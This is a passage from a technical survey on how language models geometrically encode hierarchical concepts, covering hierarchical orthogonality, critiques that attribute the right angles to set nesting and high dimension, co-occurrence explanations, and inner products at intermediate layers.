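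Golechha and colleagues are still concerned about what this means for steering. Suppose that "joy" and "sadness" are equally likely and that a steering vector raises the logit of "joy" by 2 without changing that of "sadness". "Joy" becomes 7.4 times as likely as "sadness", but the odds between "sadness" and "table" don't change. A researcher who wants to replace sadness with joy can add the difference between the two concept vectors, which also lowers the odds of "sadness" relative to "table". The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "joy" means a concept of its own or one end of a scale.

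### Parents, children and siblings in 44 models

Shang and colleagues made the broadest measurements of hierarchical angles, testing 25 vision models and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. They mainly asked whether different models encode the same differences between concepts. After they rotated one language model's space to match another's, differences such as the one between dog and cat pointed in nearly the same direction in both, with an average cosine of 0.91.

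To explain this agreement, they also measured angles within each model. They took concepts from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled images, and from a list of common words, and used WordNet to find each concept's parents, children and siblings. They represented each concept by its centroid, the average vector of its examples. For language models, they recorded activations after every layer and averaged them over all token positions.

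Before measuring any angles, they used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to 500 dimensions, subtracted the mean, and whitened the result with the vectors' own covariance. They present this as an approximation to the causal inner product, but it generally differs from Σ^(1/2), the transformation that matches the causal inner product at the last layer. They therefore tested neither the dot product in the model's own coordinates nor the causal inner product. They report no angles without whitening, so their work does not show that innovations are orthogonal to parents under the dot product.

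They compared the angles relative to the parent with those relative to a random, unrelated concept. The values below are averages:

| Reference concept | Child and reference | Child minus reference, and reference | Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

The three values are close to the theory's predictions when the parent is the reference, and the pattern holds in every layer. Children resemble their parent, their innovations are orthogonal to it on average, and siblings' innovations point partly in opposite directions.

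The comparison with a random concept adds little, because if two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0, their difference always has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector subtracted. Lee and colleagues similarly consider the contrast with random parents in the WordNet experiment largely trivial in high dimensions. The last value in the random row is high because both differences subtract the same vector. With equal lengths, it equals (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine between two siblings, so 0.73 implies that c is about 0.46.

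### What averaging alone would produce

The values for the parent may have a simple explanation too. If the parent's centroid is the average of its children's centroids, the innovations sum to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. This is true under any inner product, including the dot product and the causal inner product.

For example, take dog = (2, 1), cat = (2, −1) and their average, animal = (2, 0). Under the dot product, both innovations are orthogonal to "animal". Now consider an inner product that also counts mixed terms:

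⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ½(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

Here the innovation of "dog" has a cosine of 0.5 with "animal", and that of "cat" has −0.5. Neither is close to orthogonal, but their average is exactly zero, so an average of zero is no evidence that individual innovations are orthogonal to their parent. Shang and colleagues also plotted the individual cosines for Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and two vision models, and found them symmetrically distributed around zero. Averaging would produce this symmetry. The width of the distribution is more informative because it measures how close typical pairs are to a right angle.

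Averaging would also explain the opposition between siblings under any inner product. The formula −1/(k − 1) for k siblings gives −0.30 when k is about 4.3, which is a plausible number of siblings per parent in WordNet. Shang and colleagues do not say whether a parent's examples include those of its children, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from averaging.

By contrast, averaging does not fix the cosine of 0.72 between parent and child. For 4.3 siblings of equal length, it implies a cosine of about 0.37 between siblings. This is roughly consistent with the 0.46 from the random comparison, given that both calculations combine averages over many concepts of unequal length. The positive cosine between siblings means that concepts with the same parent resemble each other, which is a real finding about the models but a weaker one than hierarchical orthogonality.

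A better test would estimate parent and child from separate examples and report the spread of individual cosines under both inner products. The WordNet experiment used separately chosen training sets for its causal measurements, though the sets could still overlap. It therefore provides better evidence for the right angle than the averages across 44 models.

### Lengths, cosines and distances in the tree

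Under hierarchical orthogonality, the cosine between parent and child is the ratio of their lengths, which has no universal value. With exact readouts and small concepts, this ratio is close to the square root of the share of the parent's tokens that belong to the child. If animals cover 1% of the vocabulary and mammals 0.2%, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is about 0.45. A cosine of 0.72 would require the child to cover roughly half of its parent's tokens. Shang and colleagues' value of 0.72 doesn't contradict the formula, because it comes from centroids of activations rather than exact readouts of tokens.

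By the same ratio, a cosine of 0.72 would make the child's vector about 1.4 times as long as its parent's. Centroids can produce this difference in length without any special geometry, because the examples of a broad concept vary more and so cancel out more when averaged.

Which vector is longer can also depend on the inner product. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1), "animal" is longer under the dot product. Giving the second coordinate five times the weight raises the length of "dog" from 1.4 to 2.4 and leaves "animal" at 2. The theory doesn't predict how dot-product lengths should differ between parent and child.

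Vector lengths can also affect classification. In datasets covering locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) identifies a child's parent by choosing the parent concept vector that has the largest inner product with the child's activation. Doubling the length of one parent's vector would double its inner product with every child's activation, so that parent could be chosen more often without any change in its direction.

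Successive innovations are at right angles, so squared distances add up along a single line of descent in the tree. The distance between concepts on different branches also depends on the angles between siblings' innovations, which the theorem does not fix.

This structure is a much weaker requirement than exact readouts and doesn't need many dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* proves that a hierarchy with L levels and b children per concept needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions if innovations are orthogonal to parents and siblings form regular simplices. For 15 levels and 10 children per concept, this minimum is 24, far below Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

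The evidence on distances is less exact than the prediction. Under the causal inner product, the cosines between WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B broadly reflect their positions in the tree. Nava and Wyart find a similar pattern in the dot products of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from word co-occurrence. They also cite earlier work in which a linear transformation of language model activations recovered WordNet distances, which amounts to choosing another inner product. If researchers fit the transformation to the tree, its success shows that the activations contain information about the hierarchy, but not that the dot product or the causal inner product would reveal it.

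The table below compares the predictions with the measurements. "Untested" means that no study discussed in this section reports the measurement. The last column covers Shang and colleagues' centroids, which they whitened with the vectors' own covariance.

| Property | Prediction under the causal inner product | Dot product | Causal inner product | Whitened centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable concepts | Orthogonal | Mostly near 0 in LLaMA-2, but not meaningful in Gemma-2B | Mostly near 0 in both models | Untested |
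| Parent and child | Positive cosine, equal to the ratio of their lengths | Untested | Related concepts stand out in Gemma-2B | 0.72 on average |
| Innovation and parent | Orthogonal | Untested | Close to 0 in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B | About 0 on average |
| Innovations of siblings | −1/(k − 1) for k symmetric siblings | Untested | Shapes plotted, cosines untested | About −0.30 on average |
| Vector length | Child longer than parent | Untested | Implied by the right angle, but untested separately | Child about 1.4 times as long, calculated from the cosines |
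| Distance in the tree | Squared distances add up along a line of descent | Dot products follow the tree in word2vec, exact rule untested | Cosines broadly follow the tree in Gemma-2B, exact rule untested | Untested |

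## How much set nesting, high dimension and word co-occurrence explain

In the WordNet experiment on Gemma-2B, innovations were nearly orthogonal to their parents, and they remained so after the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. Near-orthogonality can therefore appear when the vectors have nothing to do with the words' meanings. Two possible reasons are that a child's word set lies inside its parent's and that the space has 2,048 dimensions. Both would affect untrained vectors as much as trained ones. Word co-occurrence could also contribute to hierarchical orthogonality, but only if the model has learned from text, where related words tend to appear near each other.

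### Emotions, nonsense categories and random vectors

Golechha and colleagues argue that the results about right angles and polytopes are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They first released a short set of experiments titled *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A longer critique with mathematical arguments followed on the forum LessWrong, and a version appeared in April 2025 in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

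The critics ran the original code and settings on two new sets of categories. One was a list of emotion words, written by ChatGPT and sorted under headings such as joy and sadness. The other was five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects. The critics also tested the original animal categories with Gemma's unembedding matrix replaced by random numbers.

All of these produced plots like the original ones. In the plane spanned by the vectors for "sadness" and for emotions in general, the joy words were centred near zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected negative values. The vectors for the nonsense categories formed a simplex, as those for mammals, birds and fish had. With random unembeddings, the animal categories still showed right angles and a simplex.

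The critics attribute the near-zero cosines between concept vectors to the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Gemma-2B this is 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043. Whitening brings a real vocabulary closer to this random case by giving it the same variance in every direction. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero between two concept vectors even without knowing anything about the concepts.

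A simplex is equally easy to obtain, since a random vector almost never lies in the flat region spanned by a few others. Even nonsense categories form separate clusters at the corners if a plot shows the same words that determined its axes, because each word contributes to its category's concept vector. Suppose that a category contains 100 random vectors of length 1 in 2048 dimensions, and that its concept vector is their mean. The squared length of the mean is about 1/100. Each word makes up 1/100 of the mean, so its dot product with the mean is also about 1/100. After dividing the dot products by the squared length, the category's words average 1 and all other words average 0, with a standard deviation of about √(100/2048) = 0.22 in both groups.

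### Six letters and their categories

The critics' clearest argument uses a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, in a six-dimensional space. They treat the whitened token vectors as orthogonal, and we can set their lengths to 1. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These categories are meaningless, so if the theorem's right angles hold for them, the angles cannot be a sign of meaning.

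The published calculation contains a mistake. It sets ℓ_blegg = a + b + c and ℓ_lant = a, and states that the parent is orthogonal to the innovation. In fact,

ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2,

which corresponds to a cosine of −0.82. The sum a + b + c has the right direction but the wrong length. The theorem requires each member's readout to equal the squared length of the concept vector, whereas here the readout is 1 and the squared length is 3. With the mean, ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3, both are 1/3, and the product becomes

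ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The contrast between two children, a − b, is orthogonal to the parent at either length, because a and b have the same dot product with a + b + c. It is also orthogonal to the contrast between bleggs and rubes. So the corrected example supports the critics' conclusion.

Whitening also subtracts the vocabulary mean, which the example leaves out. The six centred vectors fit into five dimensions, and whitening gives each a squared length of 5 and a dot product of −1 with every other, so they are no longer orthogonal. The means still behave as the theorem predicts. The dot product of "lant" and "blegg" is (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, and the squared length of "blegg" is (3·5 − 6·1)/9 = 1, so the dot product of "blegg" with the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is again 0.

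### Right angles from any nested pair

The same result holds for every pair of nested sets. Let the parent w have n tokens and its child z have m of them, let all token vectors be orthogonal with length 1, and let each concept vector be the mean of its tokens. In the dot product ℓ_w·ℓ_z, only the m shared tokens contribute, and each contributes 1/(mn). Therefore

ℓ_w·ℓ_z = m/(mn) = 1/n and ‖ℓ_w‖² = n/n² = 1/n,

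so ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0. The variant of LDA that Park and colleagues used would give the same vectors, because orthonormal tokens vary only at right angles to their mean, and with shrinkage LDA then leaves the direction of the mean unchanged.

Nesting also reproduces the rest of the predicted geometry. If a child contains m of its parent's n tokens, the cosine between their vectors is √(m/n), which is positive, and the child's vector is √(n/m) times as long as the parent's. For example, if a parent with 40 tokens has four separate children with 10 tokens each, the cosine between a child and its parent is 0.5, each child's vector is twice as long as its parent's, and the innovations of two siblings have a cosine of −1/3, as in a regular simplex. Successive innovations are orthogonal, and none of these results depends on which tokens are in the sets.

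Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but they don't need to be. Suppose that the token vectors have independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance. If the child set is nested in the parent set, the covariance between their means in each coordinate equals the variance of the parent's mean. The innovation, which is the child's mean minus the parent's mean, is therefore uncorrelated with the parent's mean, and for normal distributions this makes them independent. Their cosine then behaves like that of two random directions, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B, whatever the sizes of the sets. The critics are therefore right that invented hierarchies satisfy the theorem up to an error of about this size, provided that the sets are nested.

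The provision matters, because high dimension on its own predicts something else. If the child and its supposed parent share no tokens, the cosine of −0.71 for unrelated vectors of equal length becomes, for sets of any size,

cos(ℓ_z − ℓ_w, ℓ_w) = −√(m/(m + n)).

For a child with 10 tokens and an unrelated parent with 40, this is −0.45, and it does not move towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. So in an experiment that compares true parents with random ones, the values will be near 0 for the true parents and clearly negative for most random ones, even if every token vector is random.

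### The reply and the split samples

Park, the hierarchy paper's first author, agreed in a public reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a new version that included them.

He also objected that the axes of the plot of joy and sadness contain no estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. The critics' caption described "sadness" and the difference "sadness" minus "joy" as orthogonal, but their cosine was 0.68. This corrects the caption but is little evidence about emotions, because the same calculation on two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The cosine of 0.22 is more informative because it is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, which suggests that words for joy and sadness have something in common, presumably that they refer to emotions.

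The new baselines include random parents and shuffled unembeddings. Park concluded that high dimension could not be the whole explanation, because the cosines for random parents were not zero. That is correct, but random token vectors would also give nonzero cosines, according to the formula for unrelated parents.

Shuffling the unembeddings is a better control. It is equivalent to keeping the real vectors but making up the concepts, such as treating {dog, sandwich, running} as a child of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. These made-up hierarchies also gave right angles, which Park attributes to set inclusion. The shuffled vectors gave different results from the original ones only with separate 70% samples, which break the nesting.

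With orthonormal tokens, we can calculate what this split should do. Let q be the share of words chosen for each concept. The expected product ℓ_w·ℓ_z is still 1/n, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(qn), because its mean now contains fewer tokens. With the expected overlap, the cosine between innovation and parent is

−(1 − q)√(m/(n + (1 − 2q)m)).

For q = 0.7, m = 10 and n = 40, this is −0.16. It is 0 when q = 1, and for very small q it approaches the value for unrelated sets. It also depends on set sizes. A child with 50 words under a parent with 5,000 would be displaced by only −0.03, so the control is most useful for children that make up a large share of their parent.

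Real words for animals presumably have something in common. Suppose that each of 40 animal words has a vector made of three orthogonal parts of length 1, one shared by all animal words, one shared by the 10 words in its group (such as birds) and one that belongs to the word alone. The cosines between innovation and parent then compare as follows:

| Words used and parent | Orthonormal tokens | Tokens with shared parts |
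|---|---|---|
| All words, true parent | 0 | 0 |
| All words, unrelated parent | −0.45 | −0.61 |
| Separate 70% samples, true parent | −0.16 | −0.02 |

Whether the angle stays near 90 degrees distinguishes the two cases only when the samples are split. If the words share a large component, the class means stay almost the same whichever words are sampled. The split control shows that words in the same synset have similar representations in Gemma, which is a property of the trained model.

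When concept vectors are class means, the dot product of the parent vector and a child's innovation, ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w), is zero if and only if the child's words have the same average readout on the parent vector as all the parent's words. This is true in the example because the four groups are alike. If bird words had a stronger animal component than fish words, the innovation of "bird" would point partly towards "animal" and that of "fish" partly away from it. A cosine near zero for each child therefore means that the children are about equally strong examples of the parent. It doesn't show that Gemma has a separate tendency to place innovations at right angles to their parents.

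The cosine can be small even when the child's readout on the parent is far off. Suppose the parent is (1, 0) and the child is (1.5, 3), so the child's readout on the parent is 50% too high. The innovation is (0.5, 3), and its cosine with the parent is only 0.16. The cosine gets closer to zero as the part of the innovation perpendicular to the parent gets longer. A better test of whether birds and fish are equally "animal" would be to report each child's readout on the parent, divided by the parent's squared length.

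### What held-out words add

Held-out words avoid the problem of nesting because they are not used to estimate the concept vector. With orthonormal or random tokens, a held-out member of a concept has an average readout of 0 on that concept, like any other word. High dimension therefore cannot explain why the held-out members of most noun synsets had average readouts close to 1 in Gemma-2B.

A rough calculation shows how much similarity it requires. Whitened token vectors in Gemma-2B have an average squared length of 2,048. Suppose that the members of a synset share a component with squared length s, that the rest of each vector is independent, and that the concept vector is the mean of 35 training words. The average readout of held-out words is then

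s / (s + (2048 − s)/35).

For this to reach 0.9, s must be about 420, which means two words from the synset have a cosine of about 0.20. That is only moderately similar, but it is nine times the standard deviation for random directions. Pairs of forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "dogs", account for some of the similarity.

The held-out test also clears up a disagreement about what counts as a hierarchy. Park writes that his group is interested in semantic hierarchy rather than set inclusion, but their definition makes {dog, sandwich, running} a proper child of the six-word set above. Meaning enters through the theorem's assumption that exact readouts exist. In the six-letter vocabulary, they exist for every possible set. How close Gemma comes to having them for animals or vehicles is an empirical question, which the held-out readouts measure directly and the right angle only indirectly.

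### Words that are close in the tree occur together

If words from the same synset resemble each other, where does the resemblance come from? Nava and Wyart propose that it comes from co-occurrence, the frequency with which two words appear near each other. They counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart in English Wikipedia, gave closer pairs more weight, and computed for each pair i and j

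M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the two words. The value is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it can range from −2 to 2.

On average, this number falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between the words, counted in steps along the WordNet tree. The fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235d). For a word and its direct parent, which are one step apart, the curve gives 0.57, which corresponds to appearing together 1.8 times as often as chance. Siblings are two steps apart and appear together about 1.2 times as often as chance, and at three steps the excess is only about 5%. The decline also holds among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, so a difference between general and specific branches doesn't fully explain it.

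Under a simplified version of word2vec's training objective, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j approximates M*ᵢⱼ. If M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words in the tree, so do the dot products, and the tree determines the geometry of the whole set of vectors.

To find this shape, the theory uses eigenvectors. Put the dot products between all words into a matrix. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word so that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the numbers, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means that the word vectors vary strongly according to that pattern. Consider a tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the four largest eigenvalues are:

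| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plant words positive, animal words negative | 2.71 |
| "Flower" positive, "tree" negative | 1.80 |
| "Bird" positive, "fish" negative | 1.80 |

The broad division between plants and animals comes before the finer ones because it has a larger eigenvalue. More words contribute to it, and each plant word is closer to other plant words than to animal words, so the similarities within each branch add up. The division itself arises from symmetry. Exchanging the plant and animal branches leaves all distances unchanged, and the positive and negative contributions of the two branches cancel at "organism".

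Nava and Wyart prove this for trees in which every word at the same level has the same number of children. Their proof of the ordering from coarse to fine also requires that number to be the same across levels. The curve must be positive and strictly decreasing, but it need not be exponential. WordNet is less regular than these trees, and the real co-occurrence counts scatter around the curve. Small deviations mix patterns with similar eigenvalues, such as flower/tree and bird/fish, but mostly preserve the separation between coarse and fine patterns.

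### The match with word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, they selected 11,735 word senses from WordNet, using only words that Gemma represents with a single token and choosing the least ambiguous word for each sense. They then sampled 15-word trees from this collection in which each word above the bottom level has two children, taking up to 5,000 trees below each eligible starting word, such as "organism" or "cognition".

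For each tree, a score measures how much the subspace spanned by the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix overlaps with the one spanned by those of the matrix calculated from real vectors. The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and k/15 on average for a random subspace. Comparing subspaces avoids comparing eigenvectors one by one, which would be unreliable when several have the same eigenvalue. The word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B both matched the theory much better than vectors assigned to random words.

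A stricter control shuffled each tree's 15 vectors among its positions. This would make no difference if the words merely formed a cluster. The match was still better with the correct positions, so the vectors reflect the arrangement within the tree as well as its general topic. The result also held when a power law replaced the exponential curve. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of eligible starting words from 21 to 144, and the match remained better than the shuffled control for most of them.

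The leading eigenvectors still matched the theory when Nava and Wyart skipped whitening and only subtracted the mean from Gemma's vectors. The ordering from coarse to fine therefore appears under the dot product as well as under the causal inner product. This does not mean innovations are orthogonal to parents under the dot product, since the comparison concerns patterns across a whole tree rather than the angle between two concept vectors.

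They tested orthogonality separately, using both Gemma's vectors and artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone, which contain no information about words except their distances in the tree. In both, innovations were close to orthogonal to true parents but not to random ones.

Random parents are a weak control here too, because orthonormal vectors give nearly the same contrast. In the seven-word tree with all words included, the innovation of "bird" has a cosine of −0.04 with the mean of "animal", "bird" and "fish", and of −0.56 if the plant words replace its parent. Orthonormal vectors would give 0 and −0.50, so the tree-shaped similarities move the true parent slightly away from a right angle. But the researchers also shuffled the vectors for successive innovations, and sampled 70% of the words separately for each concept, as in the improved WordNet experiment. The shuffled vectors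 moved away from a right angle, while the artificial co-occurrence vectors stayed near it, with more scatter than Gemma's. Distances in a tree are therefore enough to reproduce the part of the result that random vectors do not.

The tests are less conclusive about the cause. The word2vec vectors came directly from the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix, so their success mainly confirms that co-occurrence follows the tree. For Gemma, the theorem requires only that similarities decline with distance, for whatever reason. A model that had learned the taxonomy from definitions such as "an owl is a bird" could produce the same eigenvectors. Co-occurrence is the simpler explanation, because the pattern appears even with a method that uses only pair counts. However, nobody has changed the co-occurrence statistics to see how Gemma's geometry responds.

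### An explanation from the training objective

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* models next-word prediction by treating a language as a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal, female and French. Each complete combination of yes-or-no values corresponds to one word. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The probabilities of "king" and "queen" depend only on the values the context has fixed.

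Two mechanisms then make a concept linear. In the simplest case, gender is independent of all other concepts, so every context that leaves gender open should give the same odds of female to male. The logit difference between "queen" and "king" must equal the difference between "reine" and "roi" in all such contexts. The vector differences for the two word pairs are therefore parallel along the directions in which these contexts vary.

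The second mechanism applies to contexts that determine the gender of the next word. The model should give the word of the wrong gender a probability of zero, which it can only approach by continually increasing the logit difference between the two words. If the context embeddings are fixed and the loss is simplified, gradient descent turns the word difference for every gender pair towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. If the context embeddings are also trained, they align with the word differences under suitable starting conditions. In simulations with three to seven concepts, word differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and almost 1, even though the dependencies between concepts were random.

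Orthogonality follows from a similar argument. If language is unrelated to gender, a context that reveals the language should not change the odds of "queen" over "king", so the resulting change in the context embedding must have a dot product of zero with γ(queen) − γ(king). If contexts and words also represent language along the same direction, the word directions for language and gender are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. In LLaMA-2, differences between the embeddings of French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

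This explanation covers gender and language more convincingly than animals and dogs. The orthogonality theorem assumes that every combination of concept values has a positive probability, including a dog that is not an animal. It also requires the two concepts to be unconnected in the model of the language, but a child concept implies its parent. The theorem therefore does not prove that a parent and an innovation are orthogonal. In the simulations, even dependent concepts were nearly orthogonal given enough dimensions, which is another reason not to treat orthogonality as a sign of independence.

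The training objective can explain why a concept corresponds to a consistent direction, and why that direction may have meaning under the dot product. Co-occurrence can explain why the vectors for birds lie closer to those for fish than to those for flowers. The two theories are compatible, because the training objective rewards probabilities that depend on the statistics of the text.

### An artefact is different from a product of statistics

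Golechha and colleagues, like Nava and Wyart, reject the idea that hierarchical orthogonality reveals a special mechanism for hierarchies, but for different reasons. Shuffling the vectors among the words should preserve the geometry if it is an artefact of the method, but destroy it if it comes from word statistics.

The right angles estimated from all the words of nested sets are artefacts, and so is the simplex shape. The results for held-out words, the results for separately sampled sets and the match with WordNet trees are not, because all three get worse when words are assigned the wrong vectors. These three results reflect something Gemma learned, but they can be explained simply by words with related meanings having similar vectors.

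The geometry can still matter to the model's output even if it originates in word statistics. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but is not driven by it. At the output layer, usefulness doesn't depend on origin, because the unembedding vectors determine the logits however training produced them. The theorem by Park and colleagues describes which vectors would raise the logits of all animal words equally, not how a model acquires them.

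Researchers could test the statistical explanation more directly by training small models on artificial text in which definitions state one hierarchy and co-occurrence implies another. For instance, the text could define a "dax" as a bird but place the word mostly near words for fish. Co-occurrence would be the stronger influence if the unembedding vector for "dax" ended up among those for fish. If it ended up among those for birds, the model would have used the stated hierarchy to organise its vectors, which pair counts alone cannot explain.

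## Hierarchies in intermediate layers

Word co-occurrence may explain why related words have similar unembedding vectors, but a model uses those vectors only in its final step, and a name such as "Babe Ruth" has no unembedding vector of its own because it spans several tokens. Most of the computation happens in earlier layers, where "dog" has a different activation in every text and there is no fixed set of vocabulary vectors to whiten. In these layers, researchers can't use the softmax formula to choose an inner product for measuring angles between parent and child concepts.

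### What changes before the last layer

At the output layer, adding a vector v to the context embedding changes the logit of token y by v·γ(y), whatever the text. Let h be an activation at an earlier layer, and let F stand for everything the later layers do to it, so that λ(x) = F(h). Adding v to h changes the logit of y by

(F(h + v) − F(h))·γ(y).

F includes attention, perceptrons and normalisation, so this change depends on the text and may not double when v is doubled. At the output layer, equal readouts ensured that the "animal" vector favours all animals equally in every context, but no such condition on v alone is enough at an earlier layer. The argument that gave concept vectors their lengths and right angles therefore does not apply to earlier layers.

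Every later attention head and perceptron applies its own weights to an intermediate activation, whereas only the unembedding matrix is applied to the context embedding. A direction in an intermediate activation may affect one head's output but not another's.

As at the output, a change of coordinates can leave these products intact. If a component reads the activation through a matrix R, then Rh = (RA⁻¹)(Ah) for any invertible A. Normalisation limits the choice of A. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models divide each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates before a component reads it. The root mean square is proportional to the Euclidean length, so a rotation would preserve what the later layers compute, but stretching a single coordinate would not. The dot product therefore has a role inside these models that it lacks in the softmax formula. But normalisation depends only on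 the length of the whole activation, so it gives no reason to expect separable concepts to be orthogonal.

### Four possible inner products

The inner product of two vectors u and v at an intermediate layer has at least four candidate definitions. In the table, C is the covariance matrix of the activations at that layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. J is the matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in h to the resulting change in λ(x).

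| Inner product | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| u·v | Normalisation uses the same measure of length | A few coordinates with large values can dominate it |
| uᵀC⁻¹v | It gives all directions equal variance and does not depend on the coordinates | It depends on the sample of texts, and a direction can vary a lot without affecting the output |
| uᵀΣv | It is the causal inner product at the last layer | It ignores everything the later layers do |
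| uᵀJᵀΣJv | It measures the effect on the logits | It differs between texts and only holds for small changes |

The matrix J can change angles considerably. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), the innovation of "dog" is (0, 1), and the later layers add the second coordinate to the first. "Animal" then reaches the output as (1, 0) and the innovation as (1, 1). If Σ and C are both identity matrices, the cosine between "animal" and the innovation is 0 under the first three inner products and 0.71 under the fourth. At the last layer, J is the identity and the fourth inner product reduces to the third. Replacing Σ with Cov(γ | λ), the covariance weighted by the current token probabilities, would make the fourth inner product measure how much the output distribution changes, which is the quantity dual steering keeps small.

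In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening with Σ helps carry concept directions from one language to another. They found the rotation that best matches the two languages' vectors, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening gave the better match in 50.3% of comparisons. Whitening with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues as Σ but random eigenvectors did so in 51.0%, so the particular directions that Σ stretches or shrinks made no difference.

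This is only limited evidence against Σ, because the method multiplies the source vectors by Σ^(−1/2), the transformation for unembedding vectors. Most of the paper's experiments take directions from activations, for which the matching transformation is Σ^(1/2). The result therefore doesn't rule out uᵀΣv as an inner product for activations.

### Where the output begins to matter

Σ should be more relevant at depths where activations already behave like predictions. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) examines where this happens by steering calendar questions such as "Three months from January is" in two ways. Input-centred interventions move the activation of "January" towards "February" by adding the difference between the two months' average activations. Output-centred interventions change the last token's activation by adding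 the difference between the average activation of prompts that the model answers with, for example, "May" and that of prompts it answers with "April". The paper measures how much each intervention shifts the logits from the old answer to the new one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, input-centred interventions had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output-centred interventions did in roughly the last third. The transition was sharp and occurred at almost the same depth when the questions were about weekdays or clock times.

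The geometry changed more gradually. Haim and McNamee compared the angles between activations from Wikipedia passages with the differences between the model's next-token distributions. For pairs of different tokens, the angles were unrelated to these differences in early layers and began to track them in the last third of the layers. Euclidean distances did not track them reliably, because the lengths of activations vary for reasons mostly unrelated to the prediction. In the interventions, changing only the direction of the last token's activation in late layers was enough to change the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect at any depth.

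A metric based on the unembedding vectors is therefore most plausible at the last token in the last third of the layers. It is much less plausible for the word "Osaka" in the middle of a prompt at layer 12 of 32, where later layers still process the activation. This argument is incomplete because Haim and McNamee measured angles with the dot product and did not compare it with Σ, and because months and hours form cycles rather than hierarchies.

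### Concept directions in the quiet part of the vocabulary

Σ and the dot product can give very different angles between directions taken from activations. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal axes of the token vectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. Acharya and colleagues asked whether concept directions lie mostly along the high-variance or the low-variance axes. They used the 27 word-pair concepts from Park and colleagues, such as verb endings and languages, and calculated each direction as the difference between mean final-layer activations.

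They then went through the axes from highest to lowest variance and, at each axis, compared the cumulative share of the concept direction's squared length with the cumulative share of the vocabulary's variance. This comparison gives a score called the Gini deviation, which is negative if the concept direction lies mostly along low-variance axes. The score was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.28.

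Random directions also have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28 depending on the model, because a random direction has about a tenth of its squared length in the top tenth of the axes, which hold far more than a tenth of the variance. Concept directions should therefore be compared with random directions in the same model. They leaned further towards the low-variance axes than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference across all 17 was 0.08. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

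Nine of these 13 models are from the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 series. Counting each series once, the effect appears in five of eight, which is weaker support than 17 separate models would provide. The paper reports similar scores for sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, but the averages, from −0.17 to −0.28, all fall within the range for random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175. These replications rule out subtracting one mean from another as the cause of the negative scores, but they don't show that concept directions differ from random ones.

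Differences between unembedding vectors show the opposite pattern. In four models, the average score was about +0.07 for word pairs that express a concept and −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. Acharya and colleagues call this contrast between unembedding vectors and activations a "dual geometry" and suggest that the model rotates concepts into low-variance directions as it processes text.

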